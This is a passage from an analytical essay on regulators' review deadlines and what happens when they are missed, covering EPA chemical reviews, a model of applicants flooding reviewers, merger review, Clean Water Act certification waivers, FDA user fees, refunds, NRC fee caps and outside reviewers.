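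In August 2023 the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main trade association, calculated that the EPA had met its deadlines on 28 of the 399 new chemicals then under review, or 7 per cent, according to Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process*. GAO also put the share on time below a tenth, but it counted completed reviews, while the association, which was campaigning for faster reviews, counted unfinished ones.

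By mid-2026 the EPA had slightly reduced its backlog of pending notices, according to the National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), but it was falling further behind on its deadlines under the Act as a whole.

Refunding fees is an awkward penalty because it would leave the EPA with even less money to hire reviewers. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse told the hearing that fees pay for 25 per cent of the new-chemicals programme. Between 53 and 90 per cent of reviews took more than 180 days, so refunding the fee for each of them would cut the programme's budget by between 13 and 23 per cent.

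### What the before-and-after comparison can show

The EPA may have become slow partly because Congress removed the default. Missing day 90 no longer risks letting an unreviewed chemical onto the market, so the agency has less reason to hurry. But the 2016 law changed too many other things to isolate this effect.

The EPA now has far more work to do on each new chemical. Before 2016 it could let a chemical through without making a formal finding, and Freedhoff said it did so for four in five. It now has to reach a written conclusion on every one, and she doubted that Congress had appreciated how much work this would take. The 2016 amendments also gave the EPA new duties to evaluate chemicals already in use, and the same office runs both programmes.

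The legal standard changed as well. Richard Engler, a chemist who worked at the EPA for 17 years and now advises chemical companies, told the senators that the agency restricts 85 to 90 per cent of new chemicals. In his experience, it leaves unrestricted only those with low hazards to both health and the environment. Writing a restriction takes longer than letting a notice expire. Part of the increase in review times therefore probably comes from the EPA's demanding interpretation of risk, which would remain even if Congress restored the default.

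Staffing is another possible cause. The EPA told GAO that a lack of resources, including staff, was the main reason it missed deadlines for reviewing chemicals. Its inspector general reached a similar conclusion about new chemicals in August 2023, according to Mondaq's *EPA’s FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements*. But the EPA has an interest in blaming its budget, and GAO also found weaknesses in how it planned its workforce and measured its performance. Engler also cited poor applications and the EPA's own errors. Since then the office that runs TSCA has lost about 40 of roughly 360 staff, Freedhoff said, so its performance after 2024 doesn't show how the 2016 rule works under stable conditions either.

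On-time performance also meant something different before 2016. GAO's figure counts how often the EPA reached a determination in time. Under the earlier rules, a manufacturer could go ahead on schedule if the 90 days ended with no EPA action, so cases would have appeared on time even if the EPA had read none of the notices. A high share of on-time cases before 2016 would therefore be weak evidence of how quickly the EPA could assess a chemical.

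The comparison is even less informative about safety, because it doesn't show how many of the chemicals that entered commerce without formal review would have failed one. The 85 to 90 per cent that the EPA now restricts isn't a good estimate, because Engler and his clients think many of those restrictions are unnecessary. Restrictions also aren't bans, so many older chemicals might have gone on sale anyway, with conditions on how workers handled them or where factories released them.

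Delay carries safety risks too. Manufacturers told GAO that slow reviews give existing chemicals a competitive advantage over new ones, according to JD Supra's *GAO Recommends EPA's New Chemicals Program Develop a Systematic Process*. Some of the new ones are safer. Senator John Curtis described aircraft that have to use an environmentally inferior chemical in the cargo hold, even though a safer alternative is approved for the passenger cabin. An assessment of delay should include any harm the older chemical does in the meantime.

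Comparing chemicals reviewed under the same rule gives better evidence on speed. During the Biden administration, the EPA prioritized chemicals for making semiconductors and developed standard methods for assessing them. Freedhoff said the agency reviewed them in about a third of the usual time and still finishes some types in under 90 days. She was describing her own policy, and prioritizing these chemicals may have slowed reviews of others. But an agency can evidently review some chemicals much faster without a rule that approves them by default when it misses a deadline.

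### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers Ready Plan for Changes to Commercial Chemicals Law* (2025) reported that in October 2025 Representative Gary Palmer, who chairs the House subcommittee responsible for TSCA, said he expected a bill to ensure that the EPA approved new chemicals within the existing time limit. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) followed in January. If the EPA missed a deadline, its Administrator would have to issue a written explanation and couldn't delegate the task, but the draft would not restore clearance by default.

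At the rate GAO found, this would mean more than 170 explanations a year. The Administrator might be embarrassed enough to move staff to the programme, or might give the same explanation about resources each time. The draft would also limit voluntary suspensions to 180 days. Under present law, the EPA can keep the fee after a late review if the company "unduly" delayed the process or failed to provide required information. The draft would narrow the first ground by replacing "unduly" with "intentionally", and would keep the second.

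The draft also tries to save time by reducing what the EPA has to examine. Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026) explains that the agency would consider only the uses the manufacturer identified, and that the risk would have to be more likely than not to occur. The EPA could also exempt a chemical that another member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had approved for the same uses. It would presume the foreign approval was sound unless the evidence showed otherwise. This is safer than clearing a chemical by default, because another regulator has at least examined it.

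The Senate committee's own draft, released in February, would sort chemicals into four review tiers but gives no timelines for them, according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*. Companies could pay EPA-accredited assessors to certify their risk assessments in exchange for a faster review. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Summary of "The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act"* also describes a "stewardship pathway", under which a manufacturer would assess its chemical using EPA methods and commit its supply chain to enforceable obligations.

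Earthjustice warns that the draft would bring back default approvals in several circumstances. For example, a chemical could come to market without restrictions if a third-party assessor had reviewed the company's own risk assessment and the EPA took no further action within a set period.

The stewardship pathway partly resembles the clinical trial rule, since the company could use the chemical only in the ways it had declared. Curtis argued that this would give the EPA a firmer basis for its assessment. But a declared use can still expose many people, and the proposal has no equivalent of starting a drug trial with a few dozen volunteers. Freedhoff welcomed the idea's creativity but expected it to be hard to run and to take staff away from reviewing chemicals. She also worried that a consultancy hired to work on a company's application might end up reviewing its own work as the accredited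 assessor.

Whitehouse asked whether an applicant could withhold information until the deadline passed and then get automatic approval. Freedhoff agreed that default approval could encourage this. Legislators could prevent it by pausing the clock until the company provides the information. This wouldn't address Senator Alex Padilla's objection that a chemical shouldn't go on sale just because an understaffed EPA couldn't finish its analysis in time.

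The industry's witnesses didn't ask for automatic approval when the EPA missed a deadline either. Engler wanted predictable timelines, but said the companies he represented had taken no formal position on the 90 days and didn't want "bad decisions faster". David Isaacs, of the Semiconductor Industry Association, supported defined timelines and said his members weren't trying to avoid review. Their main complaints were that they couldn't predict how long the EPA would take or what restrictions it would impose, and automatic approval on day 90 would only partly address these complaints.

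Neither draft had been formally introduced by mid-2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Congress then put off amending TSCA as the midterm elections approached, and extended the EPA's authority to collect fees only until 11 December 2026. If the EPA misses its deadline for making a finding, the manufacturer still has to wait.

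## Does default approval reward overloading the reviewer?

When companies could still go ahead if the EPA didn't respond by its deadline, more unexamined chemicals could reach the market in years when its chemicals office was busy. A company that expected to fail a review might even have wanted to keep the office busy.

### Four reviews a month

Suppose an office can finish $c$ reviews a month and receives $n$ applications a month, each with a one-month deadline. If $n$ is greater than $c$ and silence counts as approval, the share of applications that pass unreviewed is at least

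$$1 - \frac{c}{n}.$$

The table shows an office that can finish four reviews a month. Under affirmative approval, the applications it can't reach join a queue.

| Applications a month | Pass unreviewed under default approval | Waiting after a year under affirmative approval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | None |
| 5 | 20 per cent | 12 applications, or 3 months' work |
| 8 | 50 per cent | 48 applications, or 12 months' work |
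| 10 | 60 per cent | 72 applications, or 18 months' work |

The percentages are minimums because they assume that the office wastes no time. If it divided the month evenly among ten applications, each would get 40 per cent of a review, and all ten might be approved by default before officials had finished reviewing any of them. The table also assumes that every review takes equally long and that officials never reject an application they haven't read.

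### What an extra filing is worth

Suppose the office can review four applications and normally receives four. One comes from a firm whose product would fail review. The product is worth 1 million dollars to the firm if it goes unreviewed and nothing otherwise. The firm could file filler applications for harmless products to take up the office's time. If the office then picks four applications at random, one filler gives the bad product a 20 per cent chance of escaping review, worth 200,000 dollars to the firm on average. Six fillers raise the chance to 60 per cent.

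Each filler adds less than the one before. Going from $n$ applications to $n+1$ raises the chance of escape by

$$\frac{c}{n(n+1)},$$

so the sixth filler is worth only about 44,000 dollars. If a filler costs 50,000 dollars to prepare and file, the firm will stop at five, which gives its product a 56 per cent chance. If a filler costs 100,000 dollars, the firm will stop at two and have a 33 per cent chance. It will give up the idea altogether only if the cost exceeds 200,000 dollars.

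A firm that floods the reviewer pays for all the filler applications, but they also help every other bad application escape review. Flooding is therefore a poor investment in an industry with hundreds of small applicants. It makes more sense where a few large firms submit most of the applications, as they would at CAISI.

Under affirmative approval, fillers can't get the bad product onto the market, and they lengthen the queue for the firm's own later products. But each filler also delays every rival behind it by about a week, so eight of them would hold up a newcomer for two months. An established firm with nothing urgent to file might find that worthwhile. Affirmative approval therefore leaves some incentive to overload the office, though the harm to the public is delay rather than unreviewed products.

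### Fees, sorting and limits

A filing fee can make fillers unprofitable, but in this example it would have to be very high, and honest applicants would pay it too. A fee can help more by paying for reviewers. If each application's fee covered its review and the office could hire quickly, $c$ would rise with $n$ and nothing would pass unreviewed. But hiring quickly is difficult, since an office can't train a toxicologist during a one-month surge.

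The office could also sort applications by risk and review the riskiest first. Fillers would be useless if sorting always identified the bad product, but sorting takes time. If sorting an application takes a tenth as long as reviewing it, sorting ten uses up one of the month's four reviews, and 70 per cent of applications pass unreviewed instead of 60. The office still gains if sorting puts the bad product among the three it reviews more than 40 per cent of the time, which is the chance that four applications chosen at random would include it. At 40 applications a month, though, sorting would take up all the office's time. A clever firm would also make sorting less accurate by making its fillers look risky and its bad product look safe.

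A limit on simultaneous applications would deal with fillers more directly. If each of four firms could have only one application open, the office could keep up. However, firms with several good products would have to submit them one at a time, and a firm could get around the limit by filing through subsidiaries or combining several projects in one application.

### Thirty antennas in one application

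The FCC explicitly allows carriers to combine small cells in one application. Under the rule, which FindLaw reproduces, a town may not refuse to accept such a batch and gets no extra time for the extra sites. It has 60 days to decide on thirty antennas on existing street lights, the same as for one. If the carrier adds a single antenna on a new pole, the town has 90 days for the whole batch.

The sites in a batch often use the same equipment, so a planner who has checked the first drawing can probably check the next much faster. This is a good reason not to multiply the deadline by thirty, but a weaker reason to allow no extra time, because each pole has its own pavement, wiring and neighbours.

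A town that can check only ten sites in 60 days has few options if it is asked to review thirty, but it can hire help. In its 2018 order, published in the Federal Register, the FCC declined to bar towns from using outside contractors and let them recover reasonable costs through fees. Those fees can't exceed a reasonable approximation of the costs, so a town can't set them high enough to discourage large batches.

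A large batch is also risky for the carrier. An early notice of missing documents restarts the clock for the whole application, so a missing drawing for one pole could delay the other twenty-nine. If the town misses the deadline, it can still tell a judge that it needed more time for so many sites, whereas under deemed approval the carrier would get all thirty permits.

### The merger surge of 2021

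Merger review is a better test of the model because there are more filings and companies can usually close their deal if the FTC and the Justice Department let the 30-day waiting period expire. The agencies received more than 1,700 notices in the first six months of 2021, compared with just over 2,000 in all of 2020, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Says It Is Struggling to Keep Up With Merger Filings* (2021). The monthly rate had risen by about 70 per cent. *FTC Promises More Rigorous Merger Reviews* (2021), by the law firm Mintz, reported that the FTC thought it might receive 3,500 by the end of the year.

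The agencies use the 30 days to sort merger notices, and they investigate only a few in depth by sending second requests. *Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (Wilson, 2021) puts this share at between 2.2 and 3.9 per cent a year from 2010 to 2019. At the 273 notices a month it reports for the latest twelve months, the same share would mean six to eleven in-depth investigations a month, compared with four to seven at the 2020 rate. The surge may therefore have added only a few in-depth investigations a month, but the agencies still had to look at each of the other notices within its 30 days.

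On 3 August 2021 the FTC announced that it had begun sending form letters to companies whose deals it could not fully investigate in time. It told them that the investigation remained open and that it might later decide the deal was unlawful. It warned that companies that went ahead did so "at their own risk". The law firm Steptoe pointed out in *The FTC Inserts More Uncertainty Into the HSR Review Process* that the letters restated existing law, since the agencies could already challenge a merger after letting the waiting period expire.

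The power to sue later makes escaping review less valuable, but perhaps not by much. If the firm in the earlier example faced a one-in-ten chance of losing its million dollars in a later case, its first filler would still be worth 180,000 dollars. Wilson, who opposed the letters, called challenges to deals that had been through review "understandably rare". They also require a lot of staff, and an agency too busy to investigate a merger may well still be too busy to sue over it months later. Before Congress introduced the notice system in 1976, officials had to fight long cases to break up companies that had already combined, which Congressman Peter Rodino compared to unscrambling an omelette.

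Wilson also worried that companies that had filed everything the law required would no longer know when they were safe. The surge slowed harmless deals too. In February the agencies had suspended their practice of letting such deals close before the 30 days were up. They called the suspension temporary, but it was still in place in August.

Companies can also voluntarily give the agencies more time. A buyer that expects a second request can withdraw its notice near the end of the 30 days and refile it, which starts a new waiting period. Answering a second request can take six months or more and cost millions of dollars, according to Mintz, so waiting another month is often worthwhile if it settles the agency's doubts.

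But agreements on timing don't guarantee a decision. 7-Eleven's parent company and Marathon Petroleum extended the timetable for their deal several times. In May 2021 the FTC still hadn't ordered them to sell any assets, although all the commissioners had reason to believe the deal was illegal, Wilson wrote. She blamed the Commission for leaving consumers unprotected.

### Was anyone flooding the FTC?

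The surge doesn't look like an attempt to overwhelm the FTC. Filing merger notices just to burden the agency would be very expensive, because each one needs a real buyer, a real seller and a deal worth at least $92 million. The companies involved were mostly pursuing unrelated deals, and all of them would have shared any benefit from distracting the FTC. The comparison with 2020 also exaggerates the jump, since dealmaking had slowed for part of that year.

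It is less clear whether the number of notices was the problem. Wilson pointed out that the agencies had handled an average of 359 notices a month from 1996 to 2000, nearly 90 more a month than in the latest twelve months. The Justice Department, which reviews mergers under the same deadlines, didn't seem to be running late. She suspected that the FTC had started treating more deals as suspicious. Under the usual standards, about 95 per cent of deals were harmless or beneficial, so an agency that doubted 10 or 15 per cent would have two or three times as many to investigate.

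Her comparison shows that $c$ depends on how closely reviewers look, but it doesn't show that the FTC could have kept up, because it leaves out how many staff the agencies had in each period and how complicated the deals were. The FTC seems to have wanted to look more closely. In *Making the Second Request Process Both More Streamlined and More Rigorous*, Holly Vedova, who ran its competition bureau, announced further changes to second requests to make the best use of "limited resources". Mintz noted that one change might broaden what the FTC asked for.

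Evidence of deliberate flooding would be applications that the applicant abandoned once its doubtful product was approved, or a few firms filing far more applications than they could use. Internal documents would be stronger evidence. The merger surge offers none of this. Carriers file applications for small cells in large batches, but they want to build those antennas. Senator Whitehouse asked about chemical companies holding back information until a deadline passes, but he was describing something applicants could do and didn't name a company that had done it.

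The evidence of ordinary overload is much stronger. The FTC reported it as it happened, along with the number of merger notices. GAO found it at the EPA, where most new-chemical reviews ran late for years. The FTC and the EPA both had an interest in blaming their workload, but the rise in merger notices and the late chemical reviews are documented.

Flooding could still happen. In merger review, a company that gets past the deadline can still face a lawsuit, and a carrier whose small-cell application is overdue for a decision has to bring one. A permanent approval that was cheap to apply for and very valuable would be a bigger temptation. But a legislature has reason to worry about default approval even if it doesn't expect bad faith, because when ten honest applicants file in the same month, the same 60 per cent of applications pass unreviewed.

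### How reviewers defend themselves

Officials who don't want to approve an application they haven't read can tell the applicant that something is missing, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. They can also refuse the application before the deadline, or ask the applicant to withdraw it and file again. All of these take less time than reading the application.

This changes the model's result considerably. Suppose a letter takes a twentieth as long as a review. An office with ten applications can then review three, send letters about the other seven and still have time to spare, so nothing passes unreviewed. But the seven come back the following month along with ten new ones, which recreates the queue that default approval was supposed to abolish. The queue is also harder to see, because officially the office has met every deadline.

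The best-documented example comes from the Clean Water Act. Under section 401, a company that needs a federal licence for a project that may discharge into a state's waters must usually ask the state to certify that the discharge will meet water-quality requirements. If the state denies certification, the federal agency can't issue the licence. If the state fails to act "within a reasonable period of time (which shall not exceed one year)", it waives the certification requirement. A waiver is milder than deemed approval because the federal agency must still decide whether to grant the licence.

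### One letter a year on the Klamath River

PacifiCorp ran a series of hydroelectric dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California under a licence that ran from 1954 to 2006. In 2004 it proposed to relicense the upper dams and retire the lower ones, presumably because the lower ones weren't worth the cost of upgrading. After the licence expired, it kept the dams running on annual interim licences, although the dams didn't meet modern environmental standards. FERC, which licenses hydropower dams, could not decide on the proposal until both states had dealt with the certification requests the company filed in 2006.

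In 2010 PacifiCorp, the two states and others agreed on a plan to retire the lower dams by 2020. The company would pay for interim environmental measures, and the states would pause their reviews. To stop the one-year limit from taking effect, PacifiCorp would withdraw and refile its requests as often as necessary. Each year it sent a one-page letter that withdrew the request and resubmitted the same one.

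The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, was not a party to the agreement. In 2012 it asked FERC to declare that the states had waived their authority over the project. FERC refused, reasoning that each letter created a new request with its own one-year deadline. In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the tribe, holding that the resubmissions "were not new requests at all" and that both states had waived that authority.

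The default in section 401 is meant to stop a state from holding up a federal licence indefinitely. PacifiCorp, the applicant the default would normally protect, had signed a contract to avoid it. The company could keep operating while it waited, so delay harmed it much less than it would harm a firm with an unbuilt depot. An applicant in that position has little reason to enforce a deadline. The people downstream wanted a decision, and it took them more than six years to get a ruling that the deadline had passed.

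FERC argued that a waiver would achieve nothing because it would then have to deny PacifiCorp's licence. The company would have to file a plan to retire the dams, and the states would have to certify that plan too. The court replied that practical concerns couldn't override the statute, and that if FERC had recognised the waiver when it first occurred, work to retire the dams might already be under way.

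Long waits were common, though the Klamath agreement was unusual. When the parties wrote their briefs, 27 of the 43 licence applications before FERC were waiting for a state's certification, four of them for more than a decade. FERC complained that states commonly used section 401 to hold licensing hostage. The count doesn't show how many of those applicants had gone along with the delay, as PacifiCorp had, or how many of the states were simply short of staff. Still, 43 applications is a small number nationwide.

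The court declined to decide how different a request must be to count as new, or whether a company may withdraw its request and submit a wholly new one. PacifiCorp's file had been complete for years, so the judges also didn't need to decide what a state should do if it can't finish its review within a year. Another federal appeals court had suggested that such a state could deny the request without prejudice, which lets the applicant reapply, or ask the applicant to withdraw and resubmit it.

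### What states and the EPA did next

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2019, according to Troutman's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Clean Water Act Section 401 Case*. By 2020, the lower court's ruling had come up in a dispute over another Californian hydropower project, which FERC (2020) had to resolve.

States have used both methods the other appeals court suggested. Mondaq's *EPA Proposes Limitations to States' Clean Water Act Section 401 Permitting Power* lists California among the states that refused requests without prejudice or asked applicants to withdraw them. A refusal without prejudice is safer for the state because the state has clearly acted. But it can be worse for the applicant than waiting, since it blocks the federal licence while the applicant starts again.

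States can also delay the start of the one-year review period by asking for more documents. The industry group GPA Midstream complained in *Final Association Comments on 2026 CWA 401 Proposal* (2026) that states lengthened their reviews by "subjectively redefining completeness or receipt" of a request.

The extra time is sometimes useful. The owner of the Conowingo Dam agreed to $340 million in improvements while negotiating its certification with Maryland and environmental groups, according to ENR's *EPA Rule to Speed Project Approvals Limits Scope of State Clean Water*. A state that had to decide quickly might have obtained less. But a state can also use its power to delay to obtain things that have little to do with water. Certification conditions have included support for a feral pig task force, the National Hydropower Association reports in Breakthrough Journal's *The Unmistakable Need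 for BAAJA’s Clean Water Act 401 Reform*.

The EPA tightened the deadline in a final rule on 2 December 2026. The rule bars states and tribes from asking an applicant to withdraw and resubmit a request, and it sets one national checklist of what a request must contain before the review begins (EPA, 2026). The January proposal would also have abolished an automatic six-month extension in the existing regulations (Mondaq, *The Pendulum Swings Back*). The new rule takes effect 60 days after official publication (Headwaters Wire, *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews*, 2026).

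The checklist addresses the dispute over completeness fairly well, since both sides can tell in advance when the year will start. The ban on requested withdrawals may achieve less. An applicant who expects a refusal can still withdraw without being asked, and it would be hard to prove that a state official had hinted at it. A state that runs short of time can also still refuse. In comments on the proposal, the California State Water Resources Control Board (2026) said it would fall back on state law to protect its waters, at extra cost to the state and applicants, and warned that this might not always be possible.

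The day after the EPA announced its rule, President Trump signed a permitting law that also changes Clean Water Act reviews (Neenan, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, 2026). Breakthrough Journal, which supported the bill before it passed, wrote that it would make refusals harder for states to justify and would still let people challenge certification decisions in court. But nobody could sue if a state waived certification. An overworked state agency would then have a legal reason to waive by letting the year run out, because a refusal could bring a lawsuit.

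## What other consequences can a missed deadline carry, and do they work?

Under default approval, the public bears the risk when a regulator runs late, because an application can go ahead unchecked. A legislature can instead penalize the agency, or let the applicant turn to an outside engineer, a higher authority or a judge. It can also try to reduce delays by funding more reviewers, as Congress did for new drugs in 1992.

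### Fees for faster drug reviews

In the late 1980s the FDA took an average of 29 months to review a drug application, according to the *FDA User Fee Issue Brief* (2023) from ASPE, a policy office in the US health department. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviews, and in return the agency agreed to decide 90 per cent of applications on time. The deadline for a standard drug was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. For a priority drug, one that would improve significantly on existing treatments, the deadline was six months.

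If the FDA misses a target for reviewing a drug, the drug stays off the market. KFF Health News reports in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* that no law requires the agency to meet its targets. But Congress renews the fees that help pay FDA staff for only five years at a time, and a poor record could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars, according to Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*.

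The early results were good. Between 1993 and 2001, the FDA increased its reviewing staff from about 1,300 to 2,300, and the median time to approve a standard drug fell from 27 months to 14, according to GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002). The fees and the targets began together, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed to the faster approvals.

Later approval times suggest that the target alone had not sped up reviews. After 1997 the FDA had two months less to review a standard drug. Yet the median approval time for standard drugs with an active ingredient new to the US market rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2001. Fee income had fallen short of the FDA's forecast while the workload grew.

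A drug can take 20 months to approve without the FDA missing a target, because the target applies to each round of review. The agency can meet it by sending the company a letter that lists the drug's problems. When the company answers, another round begins. GAO's approval times include every round and the months companies spent preparing their answers.

Some of the money for the improvement came from other parts of the agency. To continue collecting fees, the FDA had to spend at least as much of its own budget on drug reviews as it had before, adjusted for inflation. Officials told GAO that this requirement may have contributed to a decline in the share of the budget that went to other work, such as food safety and medical devices. The FDA also lost most kinds of scientific reviewers at a higher rate than other federal health agencies did.

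The arrangement has lasted, and the FDA still meets most of its review targets. The agency's *Performance Report to Congress* records that it met all ten for submissions received in fiscal year 2024 and was meeting eight of ten for 2025 when that year ended. It has done worse at times. Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal* described a marked return of missed dates after more than a decade of very high punctuality. Still, the median time from submission to approval for novel drugs was 11.7 months in 2024, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*.

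### Drugs approved just before the deadline

A reviewer facing a deadline may approve a drug that needed another month of review. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline than among drugs it had approved at other times.

The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the figures. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency's drug centre, also objected that the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before their deadlines. Carpenter admitted mistakes in the data and published corrected numbers, but stood by his conclusion. Fierce Healthcare's *Spotlight* reported that in the corrected data for 1993 to 2005, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near their deadlines later had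 severe safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of the 226 others.

Only 28 per cent of the drugs in that comparison count as near-deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority". The two sides may have counted time differently. The 2012 paper measures time from a drug's first submission, so a drug that the FDA approved on the last day of a second round would fall among the "others". If the 2008 study did the same, its comparison group included many drugs that companies had resubmitted with more evidence, and those drugs were probably safer.

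The percentages are also based on few drugs, about 13 in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the gap would shrink from 15 versus 5 per cent to about 11 versus 7 per cent.

In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues returned to the question with more data. They first estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still under review in each month. For priority drugs, which had a six-month target, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four. Before 1992, approvals had been unusually slow in month six. When Congress cut the target for standard drugs from 12 months to 10, the peak moved from month 12 to month 10. This is good evidence that the deadline itself changed the timing, since extra staff alone would not have concentrated approvals in a particular month.

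The drop afterwards is less clear. The paper highlights a nearly twelvefold fall in the likelihood for priority drugs between months six and eight, but the likelihood was still high in months seven and nine.

The analysis then tracked 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. For drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. These estimates allowed for the disease each drug treated, its priority status and the company's experience. In the paper's interpretation, data on the FDA's advisory committees suggest that the rush cut short the last stage of review, when officials settle the label and plan how to manage a drug's risks.

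Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported clear errors in the data and obvious confounding factors that the analysis had left out. After they corrected both, the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, although no rule requires it. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. This makes it more believable that rushing does harm, but also suggests that abolishing official deadlines wouldn't stop reviewers from rushing, since they seem to set their own.

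Comparisons of drug withdrawals before and after the 1992 Act are inconclusive. GAO found that 1.56 per cent of new drugs approved in 1993–96 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 5.34 per cent of those approved in 1997–2000. But between the eight years before the Act and the eight years after it, the share rose only from 3.10 to 3.47 per cent. The FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to support a trend.

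The effect on timing is well established. The effect on safety is plausible but contested, and even if it is real, patients who got good drugs sooner may have gained more than others lost.

None of this research tests deemed approval. Regulators in the United States or abroad approved every drug in these studies, so the results can't show how much harm comes from approving applications that nobody has read. The studies also leave out drugs that regulators refused. Carpenter and colleagues note that a refusal just before the deadline often returns the work to the company and risks the agency's reputation much less than an approval does.

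### Giving the fee back

English councils must refund the planning fee if they take more than 16 weeks over a small application, or 26 weeks over a major one. The refund isn't due if the applicant has agreed in writing to a longer period, so councils that are running late often ask for an extension. An applicant who wants permission has little reason to annoy the council by refusing over a fee. The EPA can similarly keep its fees by suspending reviews.

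A refund also covers very little of the applicant's loss from delay. Suppose the fee for the depot in the first section was 2,000 dollars and delay cost the firm 5,000 dollars a day. The refund would cover less than ten hours of delay.

Pennsylvania has had more encouraging results. Its agencies catalogued about 2,400 types of permit, licence and certificate and set a processing time for each, according to MyChesCo's *Pennsylvania Launches PAyback.pa.gov for Guaranteed Refunds on Unprocessed Applications*. Since November 2023, applicants who have waited longer than that have been able to claim their fee back on a state website. PSATS's *Good Ideas Never Get Old* reports that about 70 per cent of the permits qualify. The programme revives one from the late 1990s that covered only environmental permits.

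By March 2024 the department that licenses many professions had paid no refunds. The wait for a vehicle salesperson's licence had fallen from 12 days to one, according to The Bradford Era's *Money-back guarantee for Pa. permits, licenses is working* (2024). Delco Today's *WSJ* (2024), a local summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the environmental department had cut its backlog of new permits by 41 per cent in under six months. It also cites an official's statement that all 55,000 permits issued since November had been on time.

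The shorter waits are better evidence than the absence of refunds. The state based its processing times on the agencies' own recommendations, and an agency that recommends a generous limit will rarely exceed it. The 55,000 also includes only issued permits, so an application still waiting past its date wouldn't appear. The figures come from officials and cover only the first few months, with no comparison group. The state was also reorganising how it handled permits at the time, and publishing a promised date for each one may have mattered more than the refund.

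### Capping what the agency can charge

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, charges companies by the hour for reviewing their applications, so a slower review brings in more fees. President Trump's May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, requires the NRC to replace its nonbinding schedules with fixed deadlines, "enforced by fixed caps on the NRC's recovery of hourly fees". The NRC would have 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running.

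Suppose the NRC charged $300 an hour and fees for a review were capped at $3 million, enough to pay for 10,000 hours. If the review took 12,000 hours, the NRC would have to find the other $600,000 elsewhere, and the reactor under review would not start up in the meantime.

A fee cap puts steadier pressure on the agency than a refund does, because every hour above the cap costs the agency money. Once an office has refunded a fee, it loses nothing more by taking another year. The FDA's targets have a similar weakness, since a drug that is already late can no longer count towards the 90 per cent. But a cap also rewards careless applicants. A company that submits a poor application to the NRC now pays for the hours reviewers spend sorting it out, whereas any hours above a cap would be free. Absorbing those hours would leave the agency less money for other reviews, and *Executive Order 14300*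 (2025) also directs the NRC to cut staff.

It is too early to know whether the caps work. According to Winston & Strawn's *Reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the order gave the NRC nine months to begin revising its regulations and 18 months to finish. The final rules were therefore due in late November 2026. If they took effect then, the first 18-month deadline for a new reactor would fall in May 2028.

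### Letting someone else decide

Two state laws let builders have their plans reviewed by someone outside the city government when the city is late. Texas's House Bill 14 (2023) allows a qualified outsider, such as a licensed engineer, to review development plans once the city is 15 days past its deadline. The reviewer can't be the applicant or anyone whose work is under review. California's Assembly Bill 253 (2025) lets applicants for small residential buildings hire a licensed architect or engineer to check their plans if the city can't do so within 30 days.

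An outside reviewer adds capacity when the office is overloaded, so someone still reads the plans. In the earlier example, an office that could finish four reviews a month received ten applications, and one bad product had a 60 per cent chance of passing unreviewed. If outsiders reviewed the six applications the office couldn't reach, and missed one bad product in ten, its chance of passing would fall to 6 per cent. The firm's first filler application, meant to flood the office, would be worth 20,000 dollars to it instead of the 200,000 it was worth under default approval.

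The result depends on how good the outside reviewers are. An engineer who wants more work from a builder has a reason to be lenient, and if the firm could find one who missed half of all bad products, the chance of escape would be 30 per cent. Building plans are a favourable case because a code sets out what the reviewer must check, and a city inspector can catch some mistakes during construction. When the reviewer must judge a risk, it is much harder to tell a lenient opinion from an honest one. Both laws are too recent to have much of a record on speed or safety.

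English planning law uses a form of deemed denial. If a council hasn't decided an application within the statutory period, usually eight weeks, or 13 for a major project, the applicant can appeal as if the council had refused. A planning inspector, acting for the government minister, then considers the proposal afresh and can grant permission.

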